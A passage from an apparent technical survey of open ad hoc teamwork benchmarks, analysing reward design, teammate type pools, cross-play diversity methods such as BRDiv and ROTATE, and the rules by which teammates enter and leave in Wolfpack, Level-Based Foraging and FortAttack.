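| 4 | 8 | 32 | Away from the edges |

With five hunters on the grid, there is no room for the fifth around a single prey. The learner should then look for another prey or leave the place to a better-positioned teammate.

The cap on team size limits how much the learner can earn from a capture. The maximum is 6 points in training, with up to three hunters, and 8 in testing, with up to five. The learner's average return may rise in testing simply because larger packs are possible, so a higher score there is not by itself evidence that it has adapted well.

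The return also can't be used to work out how many prey the team has caught. A return of 36, close to what Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) scored in the 2021 test, could come from nine captures by pairs or six by packs of three, ignoring penalties. Four hunters earn 32 points between them for surrounding one prey, but only 16 for splitting into pairs and catching two. If the purpose is to catch as many prey as possible, this reward favours the wrong plan because it gives more points for catching fewer prey.

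Larger packs are also difficult to arrange. Under the rule as printed, a capture happens as soon as two hunters stand next to the prey, so at most one can be there just before a capture. A pack of three therefore forms only if at least two hunters arrive in the same step, and a pack of four only if at least three do. If one teammate arrives alone to join a hunter already beside the prey, the capture happens with a pack of two, even if the others were planning a larger one.

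Because captured prey reappears, waiting for a larger pack also takes time away from later hunts. If a pair makes a capture every ten steps, each hunter earns 80 points from 20 captures over 200 steps. A pack of three does better only if it averages fewer than 15 steps per capture.

### The penalty for standing beside a prey alone

The penalty is supposed to make the learner pay attention to its teammates, but at 0.5 it is rather small. Suppose the learner and one teammate are each one step away from a place beside a prey that is standing still. If both step in, the learner gets 4 points. If only the learner does, it loses 0.5. Let p be the probability that the teammate steps in. Looking only at this step, moving in has a positive expected reward if

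4p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0

which means p > 1/9. A teammate that chooses among its five actions at random steps in with probability 1/5. Even with a partner like that, moving in is worth 0.4 points on average. The learner should therefore do the same thing beside a reliable hunter and a random one, and in this situation it gains nothing from telling them apart.

With a penalty of 2, the threshold rises to 1/3, so the learner should step in beside a reliable hunter and hold back beside a random one. A designer who wants Wolfpack to test whether the learner recognises teammate types could tune the penalty this way for the teammates in the pool. The calculation covers only one step and ignores where the prey can run, but it gives a quick first estimate.

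A departure can also expose the learner to the penalty. If the learner is standing beside a prey and its only partner disappears on the way there, it has to back off or keep being penalized, assuming the penalty applies at every step. Losing one partner in a hunt by three does much less harm, since the remaining two can still capture the prey for 4 points each instead of 6.

The prey are part of the environment, but they are also trained. Rahman and colleagues trained networks for two prey and four wolves together, with the prey losing 1 point for each capture, and then kept only the prey networks. These prey learned to escape from those four wolves, and may be easier or harder for other wolves to catch. Training new prey therefore creates a different test, and its scores shouldn't be compared with published ones.

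The 2021 paper is unclear about how much the prey can see. The main text describes a limited patch of cells ahead of the prey, but the appendix gives a patch of 17 × 25 cells centred on it. On a 10 × 10 grid, that patch covers everything except, at most, one row or column at the far side. A prey that sees almost everything is harder to surround, so a new implementation should take the prey's field of view from the published code.

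### FortAttack

Deka and Sycara (2020) created FortAttack in *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* to see what strategies two teams would learn by playing against each other. Attackers start at one end of a field and try to reach a fort at the other. Defenders, called guards in the paper, try to keep them out. Agents on both sides can rotate and shoot, and a shot removes an opponent inside a triangular area in front of the shooter.

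FortAttack takes place in continuous space, unlike Level-Based Foraging and Wolfpack, which are grid worlds. Each agent has a position, a velocity and a facing direction. In Deka and Sycara's version, the movement actions accelerate the agent instead of shifting it by one cell. In the open version, horizontal positions run from −0.8 to 0.8 and vertical positions from −1 to 1. The fort is a half-circle of radius 0.3 at the top. Agents still choose from a short list of actions, so methods such as GPL that compute a value for each possible action can be used without change.

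The original list of actions for FortAttack has seven entries and leaves out shooting, which the game requires. *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) lists eight: four movements, two rotations, shooting and doing nothing.

The guards have to cover the whole width of the field. In Deka and Sycara's games of five against five, they first learned to stand in front of the fort and fire constantly. The attackers then learned to go round the sides, so the guards spread out. Next, the attackers learned to send most of their team up the right as a decoy while one waited on the left for the guards to turn away. In response, the guards learned to cover a wider area.

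A learner that joins such a team has to go where it is needed. It should watch the sides if its teammates crowd in front of the fort, and fill the widest gap if they have spread out. If three defenders divide the field evenly, each has to watch about 0.53 units of its width. When an attacker shoots one of them, the other two have to watch 0.8 units each until a replacement arrives, and the attackers may reach the gap before the defenders close it.

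In Deka and Sycara's original FortAttack, the guards win if they remove every attacker. In the open version, agents return some time after being shot, and Rahman and colleagues do not list removing all the attackers as a way for the game to end. The guards have to hold out until time runs out. The learner does not return, because the episode ends when an attacker shoots it.

### What the FortAttack reward measures

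The reward depends on both the learner's own shooting and the whole team's success. If the learner fires 20 shots, hits three attackers and survives while the defenders hold the fort, its return before discounting is 3 × 3 − 20 × 0.1 + 10 = 17. If it hides and never fires, but its teammates still hold the fort, it gets 10. An evaluator should therefore also run the same teams with a learner that does nothing, to tell how much of the 17 points is due to the learner.

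In FortAttack, a hit earns 3 points and each shot loses 0.1, so firing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hit exceeds about 3 percent. This encourages constant firing, which Deka and Sycara's guards also learned to do first. A learner can earn points this way without paying much attention to its teammates.

FortAttack's penalties give the learner an incentive to get shot when the fort is about to fall, which is the opposite of what a defender should do for its team. The learner loses 10 points if an attacker reaches the fort but only 3 if an attacker shoots the learner, and either event ends the episode. The average return wouldn't reveal this behavior, but the evaluator can check for it by recording how each episode ended.

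FortAttack also has two open teams. Both attackers and defenders come and go, and the attackers follow different strategies. The 2021 test raises the cap for both sides at once, from three to five. If a learner does worse in the larger game, the overall score can't show whether the cause is unfamiliar combinations of teammates, more opponents, or both.

### The two sets of FortAttack rewards

The 2021 paper and the 2023 paper by Rahman and colleagues give different rules for FortAttack:

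| | 2021 paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker reaches the fort | −10 | −1 |
| An attacker shoots the learner | −3 | −0.3 |
| The learner shoots an attacker | +3 | +0.3 |
| The defenders hold out | +10 | +1 |
| Each shot fired | −0.1 | Not mentioned |
| Longest episode | 200 steps | 100 steps |
| Width of the field | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The main rewards in the 2023 paper are exactly a tenth of those in the 2021 paper, but the test scores are identical to the second decimal place, as are their margins of error. At least one of the reward descriptions must therefore be wrong for those scores.

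The scores fit the 2021 scale. Under the 2023 rules, an episode can include only one of the two penalties, and the larger is −1, so no return can be lower than −1. Yet four of the eight methods average below −1, the lowest at −5.98. The best average, 16.82, doesn't fit those rules either, because the learner would need about 53 hits in an episode of at most 100 steps, in addition to the 1 point for a successful defence. Under the 2021 rules, three hits, 22 shots and a successful defence give 16.8.

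The scores don't show how long the episodes were or how wide the field was. A return of 16.8 is possible in either 100 or 200 steps. The 2023 description may refer to a later version of the environment, and each paper has its own code, where readers can look for the exact settings. Until the settings are clear, researchers who use FortAttack should report their rewards and episode length next to their results. They should also be careful with other groups' published numbers, because a return of 1.4 on the 2023 scale could reflect roughly the same play as 14 on the 2021 scale.

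The percentage of episodes that the guards win avoids the problem of scale but still depends on episode length. *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* reports this percentage for games of three guards against three attackers, with the trained agent as one of the guards. An episode can end because everyone on one side is out, so agents apparently don't return after being shot. The teams shrink but get no newcomers, so they are open in a weaker sense than in the 2021 test.

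### Which environment to use

Level-Based Foraging is the best place to start because the game is small, its rules are easy to check by hand, and a designer can see exactly why a particular teammate's departure matters. It is also the only one of the three environments in which teammates differ in ability as well as behaviour, so it suits studies of how a learner changes its role when a strong or weak partner arrives. Designers should probably change the standard levels, though, so that the learner always has level 1 and every object has level 2 or 3. The learner can then never collect anything alone, and the team's composition matters in every episode. To test whether the learner recognises hidden types, a designer can give all teammates the same level, so that only their behaviour distinguishes them.

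Wolfpack is better for testing whether a learner can predict what its teammates will do. All hunters have the same abilities, so the learner can base its predictions only on their positions and movements. Because the prey reappear, an episode always lasts 200 steps, which is long enough for the team to change several times. The penalty needs to be high enough for differences between teammates to matter, and the results should include the number of captures and the pack sizes.

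Rahman and colleagues' 2023 paper also tests both grid games with limited sight for the learner. In foraging, the grid grows to 12 × 12 and the learner sees only the 5 × 5 area around itself, which is 25 of the 144 cells. In Wolfpack, the grid stays at 10 × 10 and the learner sees everything within three steps, which is also 25 cells when it is far enough from the edges. These versions suit the harder problem in which the learner may not see a teammate leave. The paper's third task with limited sight is a navigation game instead of FortAttack.

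FortAttack is useful when departures should depend on how well the team plays, or when a method must handle continuous positions. It is the most demanding of the three environments. Rahman and colleagues trained for 16 million steps there, compared with 6.4 million in each of the grid games. Their simplest learner, which used no graph network or model of its teammates, failed in FortAttack with every network size they tried. They point out that an untrained learner rarely gets into position to hit an attacker before an attacker hits it. A learner may therefore score poorly because it never learned to shoot, which makes a poor score weak evidence of how well it works with others.

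An experiment specifically about teammates should fix the number and strategy of the attackers and vary only the mix of defenders. It would still have to track how many attackers are on the field at each moment, because defenders who shoot well will face fewer of them. In a supplementary experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave all attackers one strategy, but they also gave all the learner's teammates one type, so the experiment couldn't test adaptation to a mixed team.

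## Assembling the teammates

A game tests cooperation with new partners only if different partners require different play. If every hunter in Wolfpack ran straight at the nearest prey, a learner could do well without distinguishing between its teammates. In a useful teammate pool, each type therefore has some partner that can do well with it, and no single way of playing is best with all types.

Mirsky and colleagues list three sources of teammate types: an expert can write them, a designer can learn them from recorded behaviour, or reinforcement learning can produce them in the game itself. One group they cite used programs that many students had written for an assignment as its types. The 2021 test of open ad hoc teamwork combines hand-written rules with trained agents.

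### The nine Wolfpack types

Rahman and colleagues number their Wolfpack types H1 to H9 and describe them one at a time. Judging by their rules, they call for about four different responses:

| What the learner should do | Types | How they hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the same prey at the same time | Greedy (H2), greedy probabilistic (H3) | Both head for the nearest cell beside the nearest prey. H2 always closes the longer distance first, while H3 chooses between the two directions at random, with odds based on distance. |
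| Fit into an orderly team | Teammate-aware (H4), network copy of H4 (H5), network trained to control a whole team (H6) | H4 ranks the hunters by their distance to their prey and avoids the expected moves of those ranked above it. |
| Approach the prey first | Waiting versions of the greedy (H7), greedy probabilistic (H8) and teammate-aware (H9) hunters | They hold back near a prey until a teammate is close to it. |
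| Rely on someone else | Random (H1) | It picks every action at random. |

The waiting hunters are the clearest test of adaptation. Each draws a waiting radius of three to five cells and moves at random when it is within that distance of its prey but no teammate is. If the learner also stays back, the hunter will wander indefinitely. The learner should move within three cells of the prey, which is inside every possible radius, but not right beside it, because standing beside a prey alone risks a penalty. The hunter then stops waiting, and the two can approach the prey together.

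Teammate-aware hunters assume that everyone else, including the learner, follows the same rule they do. If the learner takes an unexpected route, they may leave a cell free for it that it was not going to enter.

Some of the nine types hardly differ. Rahman and colleagues trained H5 to imitate H4 so that they could avoid running H4's slow path planner. H2 and H3 differ only in the route they take to the same cell.

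### The nine foraging types

The Level-Based Foraging types, also numbered H1 to H9, differ mainly in how they choose an object:

| What the learner should do | Types | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | H1, H2 | H1 follows the highest-level agent it sees, or the farthest one if none outranks it. H2 always follows the farthest. |
| Go where the teammate is going, since it may need help | H3, H4, H6, H7 | H3 prefers the highest-level object below its own level, and otherwise takes the highest-level object. H4 picks the farthest object, H6 the nearest, and H7 the one nearest the middle of the visible agents. |
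| Join a group lift | H9 | It picks an object near the middle of the group that the visible agents could lift together. |
| Collect something else | H8 | It picks the nearest object that it can lift alone. |
| Learn its habits | H5 | It is the best of four agents that trained together by reinforcement learning. |

Leading takes some planning because followers predict their leader's target from a fixed rule, not from its movements. Suppose the learner has level 2, an H1 follower has level 1, and both can see one object of level 1 and one of level 3. The rule picks the best object below the leader's own level, so the follower heads for the level-1 object. If the learner goes straight to the level-3 object, it will wait there alone. It scores more by helping with the level-1 object first, for 1 point. The follower then predicts that the learner will go for the remaining object, and together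 they can lift it for 3 more.

All these types except H5 have limited sight. Each of these agents sees a square of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 cells around itself, with the size drawn at random. This makes the types harder to tell apart, because H3, H4 and H6 all move at random when they see no object and all head for the object when they see exactly one. With three objects placed at random on the 8 × 8 grid, an agent away from the edges with a 3 × 3 view starts out seeing no object about 66 percent of the time and exactly one about 30 percent of the time. The "nearest object" and "farthest object" types can therefore make different choices in only about 4 percent of starting positions. With a 5 × 5 view, the figure rises to about 32 percent. A designer who wants the learner to recognise types in foraging should give every teammate a large view.

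### The FortAttack guards and attackers

The FortAttack types come mostly from the contest described earlier, from which Deka and Sycara saved an example policy for each strategy they saw. Rahman and colleagues say they use five of these pretrained policies, but they list seven types (five guards and two attackers). The two extra types are probably the random guard, which is a network with random weights, and a guard trained against both kinds of attacker.

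The other types of guard leave different gaps for the learner to fill. "Flash laser" guards stand in front of the fort and fire constantly, whatever the attackers do. Another type also fires constantly but spreads across the whole field. "Smart spreading" guards spread out too, but fire only to hit attackers. A random guard won't reliably hold any position, so the learner should cover its area too.

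The attackers' strategy matters too. "Sneak" attackers spread out to find an opening. "Deceive" attackers use the decoy described earlier, so a learner that joins its teammates against the main group may leave the fort open to attack.

Deka and Sycara trained their policies in teams that shared a strategy, but the 2021 test puts policies with different strategies on the same team. Spreading out depends on what the other guards do, so a guard trained to spread out may behave differently beside one that acts randomly.

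### The 2021 diversity check

Rahman and colleagues tested whether their Wolfpack and foraging types need different responses. They trained their simplest learner with one fixed teammate type at a time and then tested it with every type. They also trained a learner on all types, drawing a type at random at the start of each episode. They trained each learner four times, with different random seeds. No learner, including the one trained on all types, achieved the best result with every type.

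This is reasonable evidence that the types are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show how much they differ. Rahman and colleagues rescaled the results for each test type so that the worst learner got 0 and the best got 1:

scaled score = (return − lowest return with that type) / (highest return with that type − lowest return with that type)

Suppose three learners earn returns of 20, 20.5 and 21 with one type, and 5, 20 and 35 with another. Scaling turns both sets into 0, 0.5 and 1, which hides that the choice of learner barely matters with the first type but matters a great deal with the second. A repeat of the check would be more informative if it reported the unscaled returns with their margins of error.

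Limited training with each type may also explain the result for the learner trained on all types. If every learner trained for the same number of steps, this one was paired with each type in only about a ninth of its episodes. It also had the simplest design in the study, so a better learner might have come closer to the best result with every type.

The check used a single teammate that stayed for the whole episode, and it did not cover FortAttack. Nine types can form 714 different sets of one to four teammates. That is too many to test in full, but a designer could test a random sample of mixed teams as well as the pairs.

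### Reading a cross-play matrix

The results of such a check form a cross-play matrix. Each row is a teammate type, each column is a learner trained as the best response to one type, and each entry is the return the two get together. Diagonal entries are the returns of each teammate type with its own best response.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, use a game that makes a good example. Two agents walk to the corners of a grid, and their reward depends on which corners they reach. Suppose there are four teammate types, each of which always goes to the same corner. Ignoring discounting, the matrix is:

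| Teammate's corner | Response to A | Response to B | Response to C | Response to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

High values on the diagonal mean that every teammate is competent, since some partner does well with it. Low values elsewhere mean that a response to one type works badly with another. A row that is low throughout suggests an incompetent teammate, and two nearly identical rows suggest duplicate teammates.

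The matrix also shows how much a learner can gain by recognising its teammate. A learner that always responded correctly would average 9 points, the mean of the diagonal, while the best single column averages 5.5, so the possible gain is 3.5 points. If this gain is close to zero, the pool can't test adaptation, however varied the teammates look.

Low values off the diagonal can exaggerate that difference. The response to A goes to corner A because it has never needed to do anything else. If the learner can see its teammate walking, a single policy of following it would work with all four types. The failures of the four specialists in the matrix with each other's teammates therefore don't prove that the teammates need four separate policies.

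Specialists can also fail for trivial reasons. As *JaxAHT* points out, two teammates may have separate best responses and still behave almost identically, because each response is so brittle that a small change in its partner's behaviour makes it fail. As a second check, the library therefore trains a classifier to identify the teammate and best response from a record of play. If the classifier can't separate two teammates, they probably behave alike. But it could also separate Wolfpack's H2 and H3 by their routes even if the learner should treat them the same, so a designer needs both checks.

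The diagonal entries can also be wrong. In *JaxAHT*'s experiments, learners trained with varied teammates sometimes outscored the supposed best response to a particular teammate. A low diagonal entry may therefore reflect failed training, so the highest return in the row is a safer estimate of the best return achievable with that teammate.

### Generating types automatically

Hand-written types are limited to behaviors their author thinks of, so researchers increasingly generate types instead. The simplest method is Fictitious Co-Play, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). It trains 32 agents in separate runs, each playing with copies of itself (self-play). It keeps three versions of each agent: one untrained, one about half as good as the final agent, and one fully trained. The resulting 96 partners vary widely in skill, but nothing in the training objective makes the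 agents differ, so several runs may arrive at the same convention.

Rewarding agents for behaving differently doesn't solve this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a kitchen game for two cooks. Two teams divide the work the same way but walk different routes. A measure based on movements counts them as different, although their members could swap partners without trouble.

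BRDiv, short for Best-Response Diversity, looks at returns instead. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, train a set of teammates together with a best response to each. The objective is to make the diagonal of the cross-play matrix high and the other entries low. If Cᵢⱼ is the return of teammate i with the response to teammate j, the method maximises

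Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ)

In a foraging game where both agents are needed to collect each object, BRDiv produced teammates that collected the three objects in different orders, of which six are possible. Across the generation methods compared, learners trained with pools that had higher BRDiv values tended to do better with unseen hand-written teammates, with a correlation of about 0.80 in foraging. The advantage disappeared with some less competent teammates, a kind that BRDiv's objective does little to encourage. BRDiv is still in use. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses it to train populations of ten and keeps five versions of each policy.

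The objective can still favour duplicates. In the corner game, a pool with one teammate for each corner scores 156 on BRDiv, while a pool with two copies of A and two of B scores 200, because those corners give higher rewards and conflict completely. Changing the weight on the differences doesn't help, since the duplicate pool scores higher on both parts of the formula.

L-BRDiv, from Rahman, Cui and Stone, replaces the fixed weights with constraints. It maximises the diagonal while requiring each response to do better with its own teammate than with any other, and each teammate to do better with its own response, by at least a small margin. Two copies of A break this condition, while the four different corners satisfy it. The aim is to find the minimum coverage set, the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible teammate. In foraging, L-BRDiv found five of the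 six collection orders in three of its four runs and four in the other. None of the methods it was compared with, including BRDiv, found all six.

### Teammates that sabotage play

A method that rewards low returns between strangers, meaning agents from different training runs, also rewards sabotage. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that begins by putting a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same training run picks it up, and the two cook normally. A stranger leaves it there, and the cook ruins the rest of the game, even though the two might otherwise have worked well together. The cross-play matrix looks ideal, with high returns on the diagonal and low ones elsewhere, but only a secret signal distinguishes this teammate from the others.

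CoMeDi, the method Sarkar and colleagues propose, generates conventions one at a time. It trains each new convention to get high returns in self-play and low returns with the most compatible earlier convention. To discourage sabotage, CoMeDi adds "mixed-play". An episode begins with a random mixture of actions from self-play and from play with the earlier convention, then switches to self-play at a random moment without notice. From then on, the agents train to maximise their return, so an agent that has sabotaged the game because of a missed signal gets a lower return itself.

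They tested this in a game in which two players on a short line try to land on the same spot, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16 percent of games between the two conventions. With a moderate weight on mixed-play, this never happened, and the new convention scored perfectly in self-play. Doubling the weight was too much, and the new convention followed the same path as the old one in 24 percent of games. How well mixed-play works may also depend on the game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that an earlier fix of this kind, apparently CoMeDi's, failed to prevent sabotage in its environments.

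ROTATE generates teammates that maximise the current learner's regret, but requires them to be competent. Wang and colleagues use a hypothetical kitchen robot to show why competence from the start of an episode isn't enough. The robot cooks well but shuts down permanently if its partner comes too close. A best-response partner keeps its distance, so the robot looks competent, but no partner can work with it after it shuts down. ROTATE therefore also rewards a teammate for the return that its best-response partner could earn from states reached when the teammate plays with the learner.

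In a five-step game with an explicit sabotage action, teammates trained without this addition chose sabotage almost every time in over a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it. Putting more weight on teammates' competence improved training in foraging, but in one Overcooked kitchen a moderate weight produced the best learners.

Researchers disagree about whether to exclude saboteurs. Rahman, Cui and Stone keep them in principle, because real teammates might behave that way. Wang and colleagues object that ad hoc teamwork assumes good faith, and that a learner gets little useful feedback from a teammate that punishes almost every action. For a test, Wang and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a low score with a saboteur mostly shows that the learner didn't guess a secret signal. Open teams add another reason to exclude saboteurs. A newcomer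 has to start from whatever situation it finds, so a teammate that needs a particular opening may never get it. ROTATE's requirement that teammates be competent in the middle of an episode therefore suits open teams especially well.

### Common mistakes

**Near-duplicate types.** The environment draws the nine Wolfpack types with equal probability, so H4 and its near-duplicate H5 together account for two draws in nine. This doubles the weight of their shared behaviour in the average score without testing anything new. Designers can merge such types or divide one type's share of the draws between them. Wang and colleagues used the cross-play matrix to remove candidates that added no diversity to their evaluation pool.

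**Incompetent types.** A teammate that acts randomly lowers every learner's score and can hide differences between learners. If all five guard types are equally likely in FortAttack, a group of four teammates has a 59 percent chance of including at least one random guard. Random guards can still be useful in larger teams, where the learner has to notice which teammates it can't rely on. Researchers should report results with random teammates separately and should usually leave these teammates out of pools for two-agent teams.

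**The same pool for training and testing.** Rahman and colleagues used the same teammate types for training and testing, so their test includes no unseen types. Holding out one type is not always enough, because a learner that trained with H4 learns almost nothing new about its own abilities by meeting H5. In Wolfpack, a better test would hold out all three waiting hunters, so that the learner never needed to approach a prey first during training.

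Generated pools can overlap in a less obvious way, by containing similar kinds of agent. Wang and colleagues found that learners trained by Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with test teammates from ordinary joint training, probably because the learners' training partners were produced in much the same way. A new random seed does not necessarily produce a new kind of agent, so the test pool should include teammates from a source not used in training. Tuning the learner's settings requires a third pool, as in *JaxAHT*.

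## Writing the rule by which teammates come and go

The entry-and-exit process sets when teammates join and leave and which type each newcomer has. It also determines how much time the learner has to get to know each teammate and whether the learner can predict a departure. Small details of the rule, such as when its timers start, can change what a test measures.

### The timed rule in the two grid games

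Level-Based Foraging and Wolfpack use the same procedure:

1. When a teammate enters, the environment draws a type for it from the pool, with equal probabilities, and a lifetime in steps.
2. When the lifetime ends, the environment removes the teammate and draws a waiting time.
3. After the wait, the teammate joins a re-entry queue.
4. Whenever the team is below its cap, the environment readmits a teammate from the queue in random order, and the procedure starts again.

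Rahman and colleagues draw both durations uniformly from fixed ranges. The last three rows of this table follow from the averages:

| | Wolfpack | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 25 to 35 steps | 15 to 25 steps |
| Wait | 15 to 25 steps | 10 to 20 steps |
| Average cycle | 50 steps | 35 steps |
| Share of time present, without a cap | 60% | 57% |
| Cycles in the longest episode | 4 | 1.4 |

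The average share of time a teammate is present equals its average lifetime divided by the average lifetime plus wait, which is 30/50 in Wolfpack. Rahman and colleagues made lifetimes longer than waits to keep teams large. Wang and colleagues reused all four ranges in 2024, so the arithmetic below also applies to their tests.

### How many teammates take turns

The effect of the cap depends on the total number of teammates, which the published descriptions of the procedure don't give. Suppose the cap is three, which leaves two places beside the learner in Wolfpack. If only two teammates exist, neither ever has to queue. In the long run, both are present 36 percent of the time and one is present 48 percent of the time. The learner is alone for the remaining 16 percent and can't capture anything during that time.

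When four teammates share the two places, somebody is usually queueing, because without a cap they would fill 2.4 places on average. Each teammate can be present at most half the time, so its average cycle lasts at least 60 steps, including at least 10 in the queue. When one teammate leaves, another usually takes its place at once, so the team's members keep changing but its size changes much less. This version mainly tests whether the learner can adapt to new partners, while the version with two teammates also tests whether it can cope with a shrinking team.

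The number of teammates matters again in testing, where the cap rises to five. If exactly four teammates exist, all four are present only 13 percent of the time. The team has three agents or fewer 52 percent of the time, and the learner already knows those sizes from training. The team also changes more often, every 6 steps on average with four teammates compared with every 12 or 13 with two. A lower score could therefore be due to more frequent changes as well as to larger teams.

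### What happens if all the clocks start together

Departures will cluster if all teammates enter at step 0, even if the environment draws each lifetime independently. In Wolfpack, no teammate can leave before step 25, all have left by step 35, and none can return before step 40. If there is a place for every teammate, the learner is alone at least from step 35 to step 40 in every episode. With two teammates, this period alone lasts about 16 steps on average. Everyone is back by step 60, and nobody leaves again before step 65.

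This pattern fades slowly. By a normal approximation, a teammate has about a 94 percent chance of being present at step 165 but only a 25 percent chance at step 190. A learner with memory could pick up this timetable in training and use it to decide when to hunt, without learning anything about its teammates. To prevent this, a designer can advance each teammate's clock by a different random number of steps, from 0 to 49, before the episode begins.

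In foraging, a common start also means that no teammate leaves before step 15, so an episode in which the team collects everything sooner has no change of teammates and is effectively closed, even though the environment is open. In a 20-step episode with two teammates, the chance that neither leaves is still 30 percent. In a full 50-step episode, each teammate leaves and returns once, and leaves again in about 17 percent of cases. It is present for about 69 percent of the episode, because 50 steps are too few for the long-run figure of 57 percent to apply.

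The shorter durations in foraging make such episodes rarer but don't rule them out. They also leave a bias, because strong teams finish early and so go through fewer changes than weak teams. If returns fall as the number of changes rises, the cause may be weak teams rather than the learner's trouble with newcomers. Designers can avoid this bias by replacing collected objects so that every episode has the same length.

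### Departures caused by play

In FortAttack, an agent leaves only when an opponent shoots it. Its wait depends on how far away the shooter was:

wait = 80 × (1 − x) steps, rounded to a whole number

where x is 0 at the closest possible distance and 1 at the farthest. An agent shot at point-blank range is out for 80 steps, and one shot from halfway along the scale is out for 40. The learner therefore influences how long attackers stay away as well as how often they leave. It gains more time by letting an attacker come close before shooting, but it also runs a greater risk of being shot first. If episodes last 100 steps, as in the 2023 description, an attacker shot at point-blank range after step 20 never returns.

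Learners are hard to compare in FortAttack because their actions affect when teammates come and go. Two learners that start with the same team soon have different ones, and the better learner may face fewer changes. In the grid games, the learner's actions don't affect how long teammates stay or the wait before one arrives, so an evaluator can draw one schedule of arrivals and departures and use it for every learner.

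Timed departures are therefore better for testing how a learner adapts, and departures caused by play for testing whether it can keep its teammates. To measure both in FortAttack, an evaluator could add a second version in which the learner's teammates leave and return on a timetable recorded from earlier games and can't be removed by shots. A learner that scores well in the original game but poorly in this version is probably good at preventing the loss of teammates and bad at recovering from it.

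### Predictable and unpredictable departures

The ranges in the grid games set a minimum and maximum length for each stay. A Wolfpack teammate always stays for at least 25 steps and leaves within the ten steps after that. A learner that counts the steps can plan around these limits. It might begin a long hunt with a newcomer but avoid one with a teammate that must leave soon.

A memoryless rule removes this information. If a teammate leaves with probability 1/30 at every step, its average stay is still 30 steps, but its chance of leaving within the next ten is 29 percent however long it has been there. A return probability of 1/20 per step keeps the average wait at 20 steps, so teammates are still present 60 percent of the time. Switching to the memoryless rule therefore makes departures harder to predict without changing the average team size, apart from any effect of the cap.

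Under the memoryless rule, about 16 percent of teammates leave within five steps, which may be too soon for the learner to work out their types. Whether such short stays are desirable depends on the application. A car may share a junction with another for only a few seconds, but a rescue robot probably works with a partner for longer. Another advantage of the memoryless rule is that short foraging episodes are no longer closed. With a departure probability of 1/20 per step, at least one of two teammates would leave within 15 steps in 79 percent of episodes.

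A good experiment would train a learner with one rule and test it with the other. If its score falls sharply when stays become memoryless, the learner was probably relying on the timetable.

### Departures that happen together

Teammates may also leave for a shared reason, such as the end of a shift or a lost radio link. Suppose two Wolfpack teammates are each present 60 percent of the time. The learner is alone 16 percent of the time if they come and go independently, but 40 percent if they always come and go together, although the average team size is the same in both cases.

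Joint departures also make it harder to adapt. If only one of two teammates leaves, the learner can still plan around the other's known behavior, but if both leave, it has to learn how two new teammates behave. *M³RL* (2018), which trains a manager to assign goals to worker agents, includes a test that replaces 75 percent of the workers at once every 2,000 episodes. These replacements happen between episodes, but the same idea would work within an episode. A designer could remove the whole team in some episodes and single members in others, keeping the average number of teammates equal.

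### Teammates that return

In the grid games, a teammate's type is redrawn each time it returns. A Wolfpack hunter that was greedy on its first visit may wait for partners on its second, and it has only a 1 in 9 chance of returning with the same type. What the learner found out on the first visit is therefore almost useless on the second. GPL, by Rahman and colleagues, deletes the learner's memory of each teammate that leaves and starts a blank one for each arrival, which suits this rule well.

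The fresh draws also expose the learner to many types in one episode. In Wolfpack, where two teammates make about eight stays in total, the learner meets an average of between five and six of the nine types. In a full foraging episode, it meets between three and four.

Some real teammates come back unchanged. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, for example, firefighting units leave to refill and then return to the same fire. If types persist, a learner that remembers earlier visits can adapt immediately, while one that erases its memory has to identify the same teammate again each time. The 2021 test can't reveal this weakness. To test for it, a designer would let each teammate keep its type for the whole episode and give it a visible label that the learner can recognise. The designer would also reassign the labels between episodes so that the learner couldn't memorise which label goes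 with which type.

### How much the learner is told

Teammates leave without warning in all three environments. A designer can make the test easier by announcing departures a few steps ahead, as a firefighter might radio that the tank is nearly empty. Comparing the learner's returns with and without these announcements shows how much it could gain from predicting departures better. If the returns are nearly the same, departures probably don't matter much in that environment.

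To a learner with a limited view, the team may appear to change many times even if its actual membership stays the same, because a teammate that walks out of sight may seem to have left. Rahman and colleagues suggest treating the changing number of visible teammates as a second open process on top of the real one. Running the same environment with a closed team would show how much of the difficulty comes from the limited view alone.

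### Teammates that change type while present

Under all the rules so far, types change only when somebody enters. A teammate could also change its behaviour without leaving, which is harder for the learner because it gets no signal to start again. According to Mirsky and colleagues, type-based methods usually assume that this doesn't happen.

The longer a teammate has behaved consistently, the longer the learner takes to notice that it has changed. Suppose there are two types, and each action triples the odds in favour of the teammate's current type. After ten steps, the odds in favour of the first type are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If the teammate then switches, the learner needs another ten steps to get back to even odds.

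Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, tested a remedy on a grid with six stationary prey. Two hunters had to capture the same prey. An agent that began a capture could no longer move, so the team failed if the two chose different prey. The teammate's type was the prey it was chasing, and the experimenters set when the teammate switched. At each step, the learner calculated how likely the teammate's latest action would be under each type. A neural network then checked the recent likelihoods for a switch, and if it found one, the learner discarded the evidence from before the switch.

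The network had to identify both the old type and the new one, or report that there had been no switch, which gave 31 possible answers. Its accuracy depended on how many recent steps it could see:

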